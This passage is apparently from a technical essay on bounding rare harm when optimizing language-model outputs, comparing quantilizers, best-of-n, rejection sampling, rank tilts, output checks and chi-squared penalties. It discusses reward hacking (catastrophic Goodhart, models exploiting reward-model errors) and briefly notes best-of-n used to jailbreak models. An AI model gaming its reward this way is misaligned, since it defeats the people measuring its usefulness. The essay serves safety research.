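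An ideal quantilizer keeps the density ratio capped, but a network trained to imitate one may not. Carey tested such networks in three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recorded human play as the base. One score rewarded a car for moving right instead of reaching the finish, another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was the points total in a pinball game, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the flawed score got a high score but poor true performance, and the quantilizers did better. Only a 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

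The theorem applied only to pinball, because it was the only task where the hidden part could only do damage. Carey suggests that the results may have differed from the theory because the quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution, and because the trained networks only approximated the quantilized distribution. The pinball data came from 380 games, so a 0.1-quantilizer had only 38 to imitate.

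### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base and returns the one with the highest score. An output x can be returned only if at least one draw produced it, which has probability at most nP(x), where P(x) is its probability under the base. No output therefore becomes more than n times as likely. This cap holds for any way of choosing among the n draws, even when scores have no upper limit. If the base produces a harmful output with probability p, the harm probability after selection is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the draws include a harmful output. For a one-in-a-million harm and n = 100, this is about 100 in a million.

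An objective that ranks harmful outputs first reaches this limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have used best-of-n to jailbreak models, meaning to get answers that safety training is supposed to prevent.

A quantilizer that works from samples has a similar cap. It draws n outputs and returns one of the k highest-scoring at random. On average, nP(x) of the draws are x, and each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so the density ratio is at most n/k. This bound holds exactly, even though a small sample locates the top fraction only roughly.

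When no two outputs tie, Beirami and colleagues give the exact distribution:

Q(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

Here F(x) is the base probability of scoring at most r(x), and F⁻(x) is the base probability of scoring strictly less. If every output has a tiny base probability, the density ratio of an output at percentile u (from 0 to 1) is close to nuⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio is then log n + (n − 1) log u. Under Q the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

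log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far lower. If two outputs are equally likely and one scores higher, best-of-100 returns the better one almost every time. The true divergence is then about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. But the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the base probability of the likeliest output. If no output has a base probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats.

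### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs from the base, but it returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/T). To find its density ratio, take the chance that the first draw is x and is the one returned, then multiply by n because all the draws have the same chance:

Q(x)/P(x) = E[ n / (1 + Σ exp((r(x_i) − r(x))/T)) ]

The sum runs over the other n − 1 draws, and the average is over what they turn out to be. No score is more than the full range below r(x), so each term in the sum is at least exp(−s). The cap is therefore

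n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−s))

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove this while bounding the KL divergence, which is at most the logarithm of the cap. The cap is lower than both n and exp(s):

| s | exp(s) | Cap at n = 10 | Cap at n = 100 | Cap at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.32 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 148 | 9.4 | 60 | 146 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10.0 | 99.6 | 6,878 |

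As the temperature falls, soft best-of-n turns into best-of-n, and as n grows, it turns into the tilted optimum. Aminian and colleagues quote a bound on how far it is from the tilted optimum:

KL(Q*‖Q) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n)

where C is the average density ratio under Q*. If scores are uniform over their range under the base and s = 5, C is 2.53, so at n = 100 the divergence is at most 0.015 nats. That number alone would allow a one-in-a-million harm to occur 1.5% of the time. The cap of 60 keeps the harm at or below 60 in a million. Using too few samples therefore makes soft best-of-n a worse approximation of the tilt but never a more dangerous one.

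Aminian and colleagues also describe the rule as adding random Gumbel noise, scaled by T, to each of the n scores and keeping the candidate with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities, so soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n with a noisy objective. The noise can help when the objective is faulty. In their experiments, soft best-of-n suffered less than best-of-n from over-optimizing a flawed reward model, especially when that model was poor.

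### Rejection sampling

Soft best-of-n only approximates the tilted optimum, but rejection sampling can draw from it exactly. The sampler draws x from the base, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − max r)/T), and draws again after a rejection. The probability that a single draw produces x and is accepted is P(x) exp((r(x) − max r)/T), which is proportional to Q*(x), so the accepted outputs follow the tilted optimum.

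The overall acceptance rate is the average of these acceptance probabilities under the base distribution, Z/exp(max r/T), which is one divided by the exact density-ratio cap. The average number of base draws per answer therefore equals the cap, so exact sampling takes more draws when the tilt's guarantee is weaker. In the three-output example at T = 1, the cap is 2.32 and the sampler accepts 43% of its draws. If one answer in 10,000 passes a test and T = 0.1, the sampler needs about 6,900 draws per answer.

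The procedure requires the maximum score but not Z. A developer who assumes too high a maximum gets the same distribution, but more slowly. If the assumed maximum is too low, the sampler accepts every draw that scores above it, which is equivalent to clipping scores at the assumed maximum.

A developer can also limit the number of attempts. If the first m draws all fail, return one fresh draw from the base without any test. With an acceptance rate of A, this happens with probability (1 − A)ᵐ, so the output distribution is

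(1 − (1 − A)ᵐ) Q* + (1 − A)ᵐ P

Rejection sampling that tries up to m base draws, and returns a fresh base draw if it rejects them all, produces a mixture of the tilted optimum and the base. Its density ratio to the base therefore stays within the cap for the exact tilt. The ratio is also at most m + 1, even when the range of the objective is unknown, because the output is one of at most m + 1 base draws. Markov chain samplers that stop early don't guarantee the exact tilt's cap.

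Stopping early reduces the average score. With a cap of 100 and a limit of 100 attempts, 37% of answers are plain base draws. Reducing that share to 1% requires a limit of about 460 attempts.

### Tilting by rank

Replacing each score with its rank rules out the worst case behind the factor exp(s), in which nearly all of the base's outputs have the lowest score. An output's rank is the share of the base's outputs that score no higher than it does. Without ties, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base, whatever the original scores were. The base average of exp(rank/T) is then

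Z = T (exp(1/T) − 1)

Writing L for 1/T, the density ratio of the top-ranked output, exp(L)/Z, is

L / (1 − exp(−L))

At T = 0.1 this cap is 10.0, compared with exp(10) = 22,026 for an arbitrary objective with the same range. A harm with a one-in-a-million probability can therefore rise to at most 10 in a million, compared with 2.2% under the arbitrary objective. Ties raise some ranks and lower none, which makes Z larger and the cap lower, so the formula still holds for any objective, including a pass-or-fail test.

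Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, introduced ranks into language-model training for a different reason, to avoid having to estimate Z. Their method trains a model to match the formula for the tilted optimum directly, which requires Z, and Z is hard to estimate when a few rare scores dominate the average. They calculate that if scores followed a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at T = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With ranks, Z is known in advance. To find an answer's rank, they generate reference answers to the same prompt from the original model and count how many score no higher than that answer.

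Training is then a regression that adjusts the model so that T log(Q(x)/P(x)) equals the rank minus T log Z for each training answer. Matrenok and colleagues report that the useful temperatures are 0.1 or below, which corresponds to caps of 10 or more. No training target exceeds the logarithm of the cap, but the trained model has that cap only if it fits the formula on every output. The harm guarantee requires errors in log probability to stay small. The regression penalizes these errors, but it averages them over the training answers, so it does not penalize errors on answers that never appear in training.

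### The rules at equal KL

Quantilizers, best-of-n and rank tilts depend only on an output's rank, so we can calculate their caps before seeing the objective. The KL divergence of a rank tilt is close to log L − 1 when L is large. The next table sets the KL divergence of all three to 3.6 nats and assumes every output has a tiny base probability. The average percentile is the mean rank of the selected outputs under the base, multiplied by 100.

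| Rule | Setting | Cap | Average percentile | Most harm from a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Top 2.7% | 37 | 98.7 | 37 in a million |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 in a million |
| Rank tilt | T = 0.0099 | 101 | 99.0 | 101 in a million |
| Any distribution | KL of 3.6 nats | None | At most 99.0 | 31% |

The quantilizer has the lowest cap because it spreads its increase in probability evenly over the top 2.7% of outputs, while the other two rules increase the probability of the highest-scoring outputs most. Best-of-100 makes an output at the 99th percentile about 37 times likelier, as the quantilizer does, but makes the highest-scoring outputs nearly 100 times likelier. If harmful outputs are no more common at the very top than elsewhere in the top few percent, the three rules produce them about equally often.

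Best-of-n and the rank tilt are nearly the same because best-of-n is also an exact tilt. Its density ratio nuⁿ⁻¹ equals n exp((n − 1) log u), a tilt by the logarithm of the rank u at temperature 1/(n − 1). Near the top of the ranking, log u is close to u − 1, so the two objectives differ by roughly a constant. The rank tilt has the highest average percentile possible at this KL, but it beats best-of-100 by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentile point.

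With the density ratio capped at 100, the quantilizer samples from the top 1% of the base's outputs and reaches an average percentile of 99.5, compared with 99.0 for the other two rules. Its KL divergence from the base is higher, at 4.6 nats instead of 3.6. The better rule depends on why the developer wants to stay near the base. The cap limits rare harm, while Beirami and colleagues value a low KL divergence because it implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities. The quantilizer also loses all the variety in the other 99% of the base's outputs.

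### Checking each output

These rules all start from fresh base draws or an exact formula. A developer who has already trained a model by gradient descent has neither, but can still cap the density ratio by checking each output before releasing it. The method comes from research on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to keep a model from reproducing a protected work in its training data. Their definition, near access-freeness, compares the model with a safe model trained without that work. A model is k-near access-free if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits for every prompt and every protected work. (One bit is 0.69 nats.)

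The strength of that guarantee depends on which divergence the definition uses. If the divergence is the largest log density ratio, no event becomes more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model. This is a density-ratio cap, with the safe model as the base and copying as the harm. If a prompt contains the whole text and asks for a copy, the safe model will produce one too. The guarantee permits this because it only limits copying relative to the safe model.

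If the definition uses KL divergence instead, Vyas and colleagues need an extra condition. The log density ratio has to stay within a fraction ε of its average, except with some small probability δ. The probability of an event E is then at most

2^((1 + ε)k) × P(E) + δ

The bound splits the outputs into two groups. Those with a log ratio of at most (1 + ε)k have a capped density ratio, and the rest have a total probability of at most δ. The last distribution in the three-output table shows why the condition matters. Its average log ratio is 0.073 nats, but the harmful output has a log ratio of 9.1 and a probability of 0.9%. So either δ is at least 0.9%, or ε is so large that the bound's first term alone is at least 0.9%.

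Later work has used both versions. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) defines near access-freeness by the largest log ratio, while *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which combines a safe model with a more capable one that may have memorized protected text, works mainly with KL. Suppose the safe model produces a passage with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A 50-bit cap on the log ratio would let the combined model produce it with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁵⁰, whereas a 50-bit KL budget, without any condition on concentration, would allow a probability of about 10%.

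Vyas and colleagues first construct a capped model from two models trained on separate halves of the data. If each protected work appears in only one half, at least one of the two models is safe for any given work. Give each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescale so that the total is 1. The total before rescaling is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models, so the cap relative to either model is

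1 / (1 − total variation distance)

In one example, two models each reproduce a different memorized work half the time and otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either work, because neither model generates the work the other memorized. The combined model's density ratio is capped at 2. But the construction is hard to carry out for language models because rescaling requires a sum over all possible outputs.

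The output check avoids that sum. Sample x from the trained model Q and calculate log(Q(x)/P(x)). If the result is above a threshold t, discard x and sample again. Any output that passes had Q(x) ≤ exp(t) P(x). Discarding the others raises the probability of every remaining output by a factor 1/a, where a is the share of samples that pass, so the cap is

exp(t) / a

Vyas and colleagues suggest starting with the threshold at the median log ratio. Half the samples then pass, so dividing by a only doubles the cap. They also show that the check changes the model by at most 1 − a in total variation distance and takes 1/a samples per answer on average. A smoother version accepts each sample with probability min(1, exp(t) P(x)/Q(x)), so an output slightly above the threshold still has a good chance of passing. The same cap holds, with a now the smoother version's acceptance rate.

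The check can restore much of the harm guarantee that approximate optimization loses, even if the developer doesn't know how the training went wrong. The near-optimal mixture from the three-output example produced harm 0.18% of the time. Its harmful output has a log density ratio of 7.5 nats, and no other output exceeds 0.84. A threshold of 1 nat removes the harmful output, passes 99.8% of samples, and caps the density ratio at 2.72.

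The cap exp(t)/a depends on the acceptance rate a, which varies from prompt to prompt. A developer can avoid dividing by a by returning a fresh sample from the base model whenever a sample fails, instead of sampling from the model again. Samples that pass then contribute at most exp(t) P(x) to the probability of an output x, and the base samples contribute (1 − a) P(x). The cap becomes exp(t) + 1 − a, which is never more than exp(t) + 1. With a threshold of 3 nats and half the samples passing, the cap is about 21 instead of about 40.

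Both versions need the probability of each output under both models. A developer with the weights of the trained model and the base can compute these, but a customer whose access returns only text can't. The probabilities must also match the way the system actually samples, including any filter or temperature setting applied to individual words. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, so the developer can check the reasoning and the answer together instead. A cap on the combined text also covers any event that depends only on the answer, but the log ratio of the combined text is usually higher, so fewer samples pass.

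Long outputs make the check harder to use. Log ratios add up over the words of an answer, so a model that differs from the base by an average of 0.1 nats per word typically reaches a log ratio of 50 nats after 500 words. A threshold well below 50 would reject nearly every such answer, and a threshold of 50 would allow a harm to become exp(50) times as likely. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) reports that published near access-freeness guarantees have values of k between 10 and 1,000. Measured in bits, k = 10 caps the density ratio at about 1,000, which keeps a one-in-a-million harm at or below 0.1%, while k = 20 would allow that harm to occur every time. Larger values may still prevent the copying of a long text, because a safe model's chance of reproducing it by accident shrinks exponentially with its length, but they do not limit a harm with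 a fixed base rate of one in a million.

The same paper objects that verifying near access-freeness for a whole model generally means going through its entire range of outputs, and that leaving out the unlikely ones distorts the answer because both divergences are sensitive to them. The output check avoids this problem because it examines only what the model has just produced. The paper also objects that someone else has to supply the safe model, and this still applies to the output check. A company with more resources could train a better safe model and report a smaller k for the same product.

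## What remains when the objective has no upper bound?

If scores have no upper limit, s is infinite, so the bound exp(s) gives no guarantee. The tilted optimum can still have a harm guarantee, whose strength depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the base. With Gaussian scores, a mild tilt keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million harm near 10 in a million, but if scores follow a power law, no tilted optimum exists.

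Learned reward models usually have no upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, points out that developers typically build them by giving a language model a final linear layer that outputs one number, and a linear layer puts no limit on its output.

### A bound from powers of the density ratio

Some density ratios may be enormous, but the outputs that have them may be so rare that they add little harm. The Rényi divergence takes both facts into account. For an order a above 1,

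D_a(Q‖P) = log E_P[(Q(x)/P(x))^a] / (a − 1)

Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. As a decreases to 1, D_a approaches the KL divergence, and as a grows without limit, D_a approaches the logarithm of the density-ratio cap.

The probability of harm under Q is the base average of the density ratio u times an indicator, which is 1 on harmful outputs and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product to E_P[u^a]^(1/a) × p^((a−1)/a). Writing E_P[u^a] as exp((a − 1)D_a) gives

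Q(H) ≤ (p exp(D_a))^((a−1)/a)

This bound holds at every order a, so an analyst can use whichever order gives the lowest value. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) derive an equivalent bound on how far the probability of a rare event can shift when a model's parameters are slightly wrong. They describe the infinite-order limit, which is the density-ratio cap, as a much cruder bound. As a approaches 1, the exponent goes to zero and the bound on harm becomes a trivial 100%.

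At a = 2, the bound uses the chi-squared divergence χ², defined here as half the average of (u − 1)² under the base distribution P. Since E_P[u²] = 1 + 2χ², harm is at most √(p(1 + 2χ²)).

For the tilted optimum, u = exp(r/T)/Z, and the divergence becomes

D_a = (log E_P[exp(a r/T)] − a log E_P[exp(r/T)]) / (a − 1)

The average E_P[exp(a r/T)] is the constant Z for a tilt at the lower temperature T/a. A bound of order a at temperature T therefore exists only if the objective's tail is light enough for a tilt at T/a. By a result of Dupuis and colleagues, the best order a for a tilt is the one at which the tilt at T/a has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million harm.

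### Gaussian and exponential scores

Suppose scores under the base distribution are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises their mean by σ²/T and leaves their standard deviation unchanged, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2T²). When σ = T, the mean rises by one standard deviation and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats.

The density ratio increases with the score, so harm is greatest when the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring ones. The top millionth of the base's outputs starts 4.75 standard deviations above the base mean and 3.75 above the tilted mean. The tilt therefore produces these outputs 0.0087% of the time, 87 times their base rate. The Rényi divergence is D_a = aσ²/(2T²), and the best order, about 5.3, gives an upper bound of 0.012% on this probability, compared with 0.16% from the chi-squared bound.

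Now suppose that scores have an exponential tail, so that a share exp(−t/τ) of the base's outputs score above t. If the scale τ is below T, the tilt gives another exponential distribution with the longer scale τT/(T − τ). The top outputs with base probability p then have probability

p^(1 − τ/T)

At τ = T/2 this is the square root of p, or 0.1%. D_a is finite only for orders a below T/τ = 2, so the chi-squared bound, which uses order 2, doesn't exist. The bound at the best order, about 1.9, is 0.35%.

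| Scores under the base | KL of the tilt (nats) | Most harm from the tilt | Rényi bound | Most harm in the KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = T/2 | 0.125 | 10.5 in a million | 12 in a million | 1.45% |
| Gaussian, σ = T | 0.5 | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 5.1% |
| Gaussian, σ = 2T | 2 | 0.29% | 0.50% | 18% |
| Exponential, τ = T/2 | 0.31 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 3.3% |
| Exponential, τ = 0.9T | 6.70 | 25% | 82% | 53% |

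In the last row the tail is so heavy that the Rényi bound is weaker than the KL ball's limit.

When the temperature T equals τ, the constant Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no upper bound, so no distribution maximizes it. Raising T above τ restores the optimum. With a power-law tail, Z is infinite at every temperature, because exp(r/T) eventually outgrows any power of r.

The tail also determines how much the maximum probability of harm falls when a harm is rarer. If the base rate falls from one in a million to one in a billion, that maximum falls about 300-fold under the Gaussian tilt at σ = T and 32-fold under the exponential tilt at τ = T/2. The KL ball's worst case at 0.5 nats falls only from 5.1% to 3.1%.

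An analyst doesn't need scores to be exactly Gaussian. A score is sub-Gaussian if log E_P[exp(b(r − E_P[r]))] is at most b²σ²/2 for every b, which means that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Using this limit in the Rényi bound, together with Jensen's inequality for Z, gives

Q*(H) ≤ p exp((σ/T) √(2 log(1/p)))

At σ = T this is 0.019% for a one-in-a-million harm. It holds as long as σ/T is below √(2 log(1/p)), which is about 5.3 here. Mroueh uses the same property to show that no distribution within k nats of the base raises the average of a sub-Gaussian score by more than σ√(2k). The Gaussian tilt reaches that limit.

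Checking the tail from samples is harder than checking the harm rate. In the Gaussian example at σ = T, the average behind the Rényi bound depends mostly on scores around 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Only one base output in 14 million scores higher than that, so the three million clean samples that support the base harm rate would probably include no such score. The guarantee therefore requires some justification beyond sampling for assuming that the tail stays light.

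### A finite list of outputs

A language model has a maximum text length, so it has finitely many possible outputs. One of them has the highest score, so s is finite and a tilted optimum exists at every temperature. But there are too many outputs to search for that maximum. Kwa and colleagues count more than 10^2000 possible token sequences in their experiments. They treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and it reaches large enough values.

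Suppose a score is capped at 1,000 and, below that cap, exceeds t with base probability 1/t². The highest score in 10,000 samples is typically about 120. A developer who took 120 for the maximum would calculate s = 1.2 at T = 100 and conclude that tilting raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 3.3 in a million. If the harmful outputs are the ones that score 1,000, their actual probability is 2.1% at T = 100 and 89% at T = 50.

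The exp(s) bound is correct here if the developer uses the true maximum. At T = 100, the bound is 2.2%. A cap computed from the highest score seen so far is not guaranteed to hold.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues study how heavy tails affect the quality that developers want. They write the objective as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error in measuring it. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so exponential tails count as light.

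By their first theorem, if a score is heavy-tailed under the base and has a finite average, some distributions have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base as low as you like. The proof resembles the earlier one for heavy-tailed costs, and gives outputs scoring above t a total probability of c/t. This raises the average by at least about c, however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. For the power law 1/t² without a ceiling, with c = 10, the average rises by about 20 points, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000.

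The theorem also holds for a language model, which builds a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

For light-tailed scores, a second theorem shows that a KL limit also limits the average score, which returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed but the error makes the objective heavy-tailed, a model can therefore get unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that selection achieves nothing. The probability of any particular harmful event also returns to its base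 rate as the divergence goes to zero.

#### Independence

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for error and utility that are independent and both light-tailed. As the KL penalty weakens, the average utility of the optimum grows without limit, provided that utility itself has no upper limit. This happens because the weight exp((V + X)/T) is the product of exp(V/T) and exp(X/T), so if V and X are independent under the base, they stay independent after tilting, and utility is tilted exactly as it would be without any error. Taking the temperature to zero requires tails lighter than any exponential, though, because with an exponential tail the optimum stops existing at T = τ.

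They find the same split between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error when selection keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because very high scores then nearly always combine an extreme error with an ordinary utility. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and utility is unbounded, the average utility of the selected outputs grows without limit. A quantilizer's density-ratio cap still limits harm in both cases, but under heavy-tailed error the gain in average utility vanishes as the threshold rises.

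Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. Weaker assumptions that look sufficient are often not. In their counterexample, utility has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the error is zero except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with a larger spread than the utility. The error averages zero at every utility level. But nearly all very high totals come from the noisy middle band, so selection can't push the average utility far above 1, however strong it is. (The paper gives the limit as 0. High totals favour the top of the band, so the limit should be 1.)

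#### How likely it is

Low-divergence distributions are only one family of distributions that score well, and Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They expect worse results when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the average reward without increasing KL. Once the average is large, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces KL with little loss of reward, while exploiting less often would lose much more.

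#### What reward models look like

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

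Since sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method used to find jailbreaks. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A model that produced it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL and raise its average reward by only 0.026.

These results come from a limited search of two reward models, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out sequences with much higher rewards. A light-tailed total reward could also be the sum of two heavy-tailed parts that cancel out, though they consider this unlikely. Earlier experiments by Gao and others found that training against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which wouldn't happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent.

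Later work also finds that reward errors can do damage without being extreme. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, report that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that a model in training can learn to exploit these differences. Their theory assumes that the error is always smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels, so the reward model ranks every better answer above every worse one. Even then, training still rewards a shift towards whichever equally good answers the reward model scores higher.

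### Clipping and squashing

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, so the tilted optimum exists at every temperature and the density ratio is capped again. The cap is at most one divided by the base probability of the top score. If 0.1% of the base's outputs reach the ceiling, tilting makes no output more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base, whatever the temperature or tail. A developer who doesn't know the tail can choose the ceiling from base samples. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten outputs that reach such a ceiling, which is enough to place it roughly.

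With Gaussian scores, a ceiling on the score removes little of the average gain. At T = σ, an unclipped tilt raises the average score by 1σ and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 87 in a million. A ceiling at 3σ above the mean reduces the gain to 0.98σ and the worst-case probability of harm to 12 in a million. A ceiling at 2σ reduces them to 0.89σ and 4.8 in a million.

Clipping loses more when extreme scores are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If a developer clips its reward to a bounded interval, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Clipping only the top preserves the incentive to avoid huge losses. The cap doesn't need a floor, which would give an extremely bad output the same weight as a moderately bad one.

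Squashing instead passes each score through a smooth, bounded curve that keeps the order of the outputs but compresses the differences at the top. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−r/σ)) maps every score to a number between 0 and 1, so s = 1/T. If the original scores are Gaussian with mean zero, the squashed scores average 0.5, and the cap is at most exp(0.5/T). At T = 0.25, that bound is 7.4 and the exact cap is 5.3. The average original score rises by 0.77σ, which is less than it rises with the ceiling at 2σ for about the same cap.

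The developer has to apply a bounded function to each output's score separately. Kwa and colleagues consider applying one to the average reward instead, and find that this makes matters worse when the error is heavy-tailed. Once the average is high, more reward adds almost nothing, so the optimizer can improve the objective more by reducing the KL divergence. Every near-optimal model then has almost no more utility than the base model.

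### Discretizing

Rounding scores to a grid does not alone bound them, since an unbounded score can still round to arbitrarily high grid points. The rounded scores are bounded only if the number of levels is finite. The method of Viswanathan and colleagues has finitely many levels because it ranks groups of answers. It runs the reward model several times on each answer with random parts of the network switched off, which gives a spread of scores. It then groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and replaces each score with the rank of its group.

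With m groups, ranks differ by at most m − 1, so the exact tilt has a cap of exp((m − 1)/T), or about 7.4 for three groups at T = 1. Grouping also makes ties at the top more common, so the much stronger limit for cases where harmless outputs share the top score can apply.

The developer gives up the distinctions within each group. Viswanathan and colleagues found that grouping made reward models much less likely to separate equally good answers on a benchmark that includes them, and somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad ones. In a simulated task that mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style, training on the raw mixture favoured style and hurt performance on the instructions, while training on grouped scores preserved that performance. On three public tests of instruction following and mathematics, grouping was never significantly worse than the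 raw reward and was often much better.

### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Changing the penalty can limit harm without changing the scores. If the penalty is T times the chi-squared divergence, the best distribution has the density ratio

u(x) = max(0, 1 + (r(x) − λ)/T)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. The constant λ is never below the base average of r, so no ratio above zero exceeds 1 + (r(x) − E_P[r])/T. For a bounded objective, that gives a cap of 1 + s. At s = 10, no output becomes more than 11 times likelier, compared with exp(10), or about 22,000 times, under a KL penalty.

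If the objective has no upper bound, the ratio has no cap, but a finite standard deviation σ is enough for a harm guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at order 2,

Q(H) ≤ p + (σ/T)√p

At σ = T, this is 0.1% for a one-in-a-million harm, whatever the shape of the tail. With a KL penalty, a finite standard deviation gives no guarantee. If the tail is known, the limit is much lower than 0.1%. For an exponential tail with scale T, the probability of harm is at most about 15 in a million, even though the KL-penalized optimum doesn't exist for that tail.

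The next table compares the methods on a Gaussian objective. Gains are in standard deviations of the base's scores.

| Method | Rise in average score | Most harm from a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, T = σ | 1.00 | 87 in a million |
| Ceiling at 3σ, KL penalty, T = σ | 0.98 | 12 in a million |
| Chi-squared penalty, T = σ | 0.82 | 5.8 in a million |
| Chi-squared penalty, T = 0.68σ | 1.00 | 7.9 in a million |
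| Quantilizer, top 38% | 1.00 | 2.6 in a million |

For the same rise in average score, the chi-squared penalty allows about a tenth of the harm the KL penalty does, but it uses about 0.63 nats of KL divergence instead of 0.5. The quantilizer allows even less harm, as Taylor's theorem implies, and uses about 0.96 nats.

The chi-squared penalty also makes approximate optimization safer. If a distribution falls short of the best attainable value by d, the mean squared difference between its density ratio and the optimal one, taken under the base distribution, is at most 2d/T. Its harm rate can therefore exceed the optimum's by at most √(2pd/T). For a shortfall of 0.01T, this bound is 0.014%, compared with 0.18% for the KL-penalized example at s = 1.

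Limiting the chi-squared divergence also prevents catastrophic Goodhart if the error has a finite standard deviation. A chi-squared divergence of c can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √(2c). Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but meets this condition. The power law 1/t² doesn't meet it because its variance is infinite.

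Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method. Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of each answer's density ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The KL part keeps every answer's probability above zero, which a chi-squared penalty alone does not.

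At the optimum for this combined penalty, u + log u differs by at most s between any two outputs. Some output has a ratio u of at most 1, so the highest ratio is at most 1 + s. Huang and colleagues prove a cap of this size, up to constants. They wanted to stop models from exploiting errors in rewards learned from limited data, not to limit rare harm. With enough data, their method learns to match any distribution that the base covers well, even if the data cover other distributions poorly.

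One experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarizing online posts. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the win rates after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes they were 48.0% and 38.0%. With a weight of 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. These win rates measure the quality of typical summaries, and the experiment didn't test the cap on rare outputs.

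A chi-squared penalty loses the most performance when good answers are rare. In the earlier test, which one base answer in 10,000 passes, a KL penalty at T = 0.1 raises the pass rate to 69%, while a chi-squared penalty at the same temperature raises it to only 0.11%. Lowering the chi-squared temperature to about 0.000145 also gives 69%, but the resulting distribution is the same as the KL tilt. With only two scores, the pass rate determines any rule that treats equally scored answers alike, so at an equal pass rate the chi-squared penalty gives no extra protection.

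## What happens when selection is repeated?

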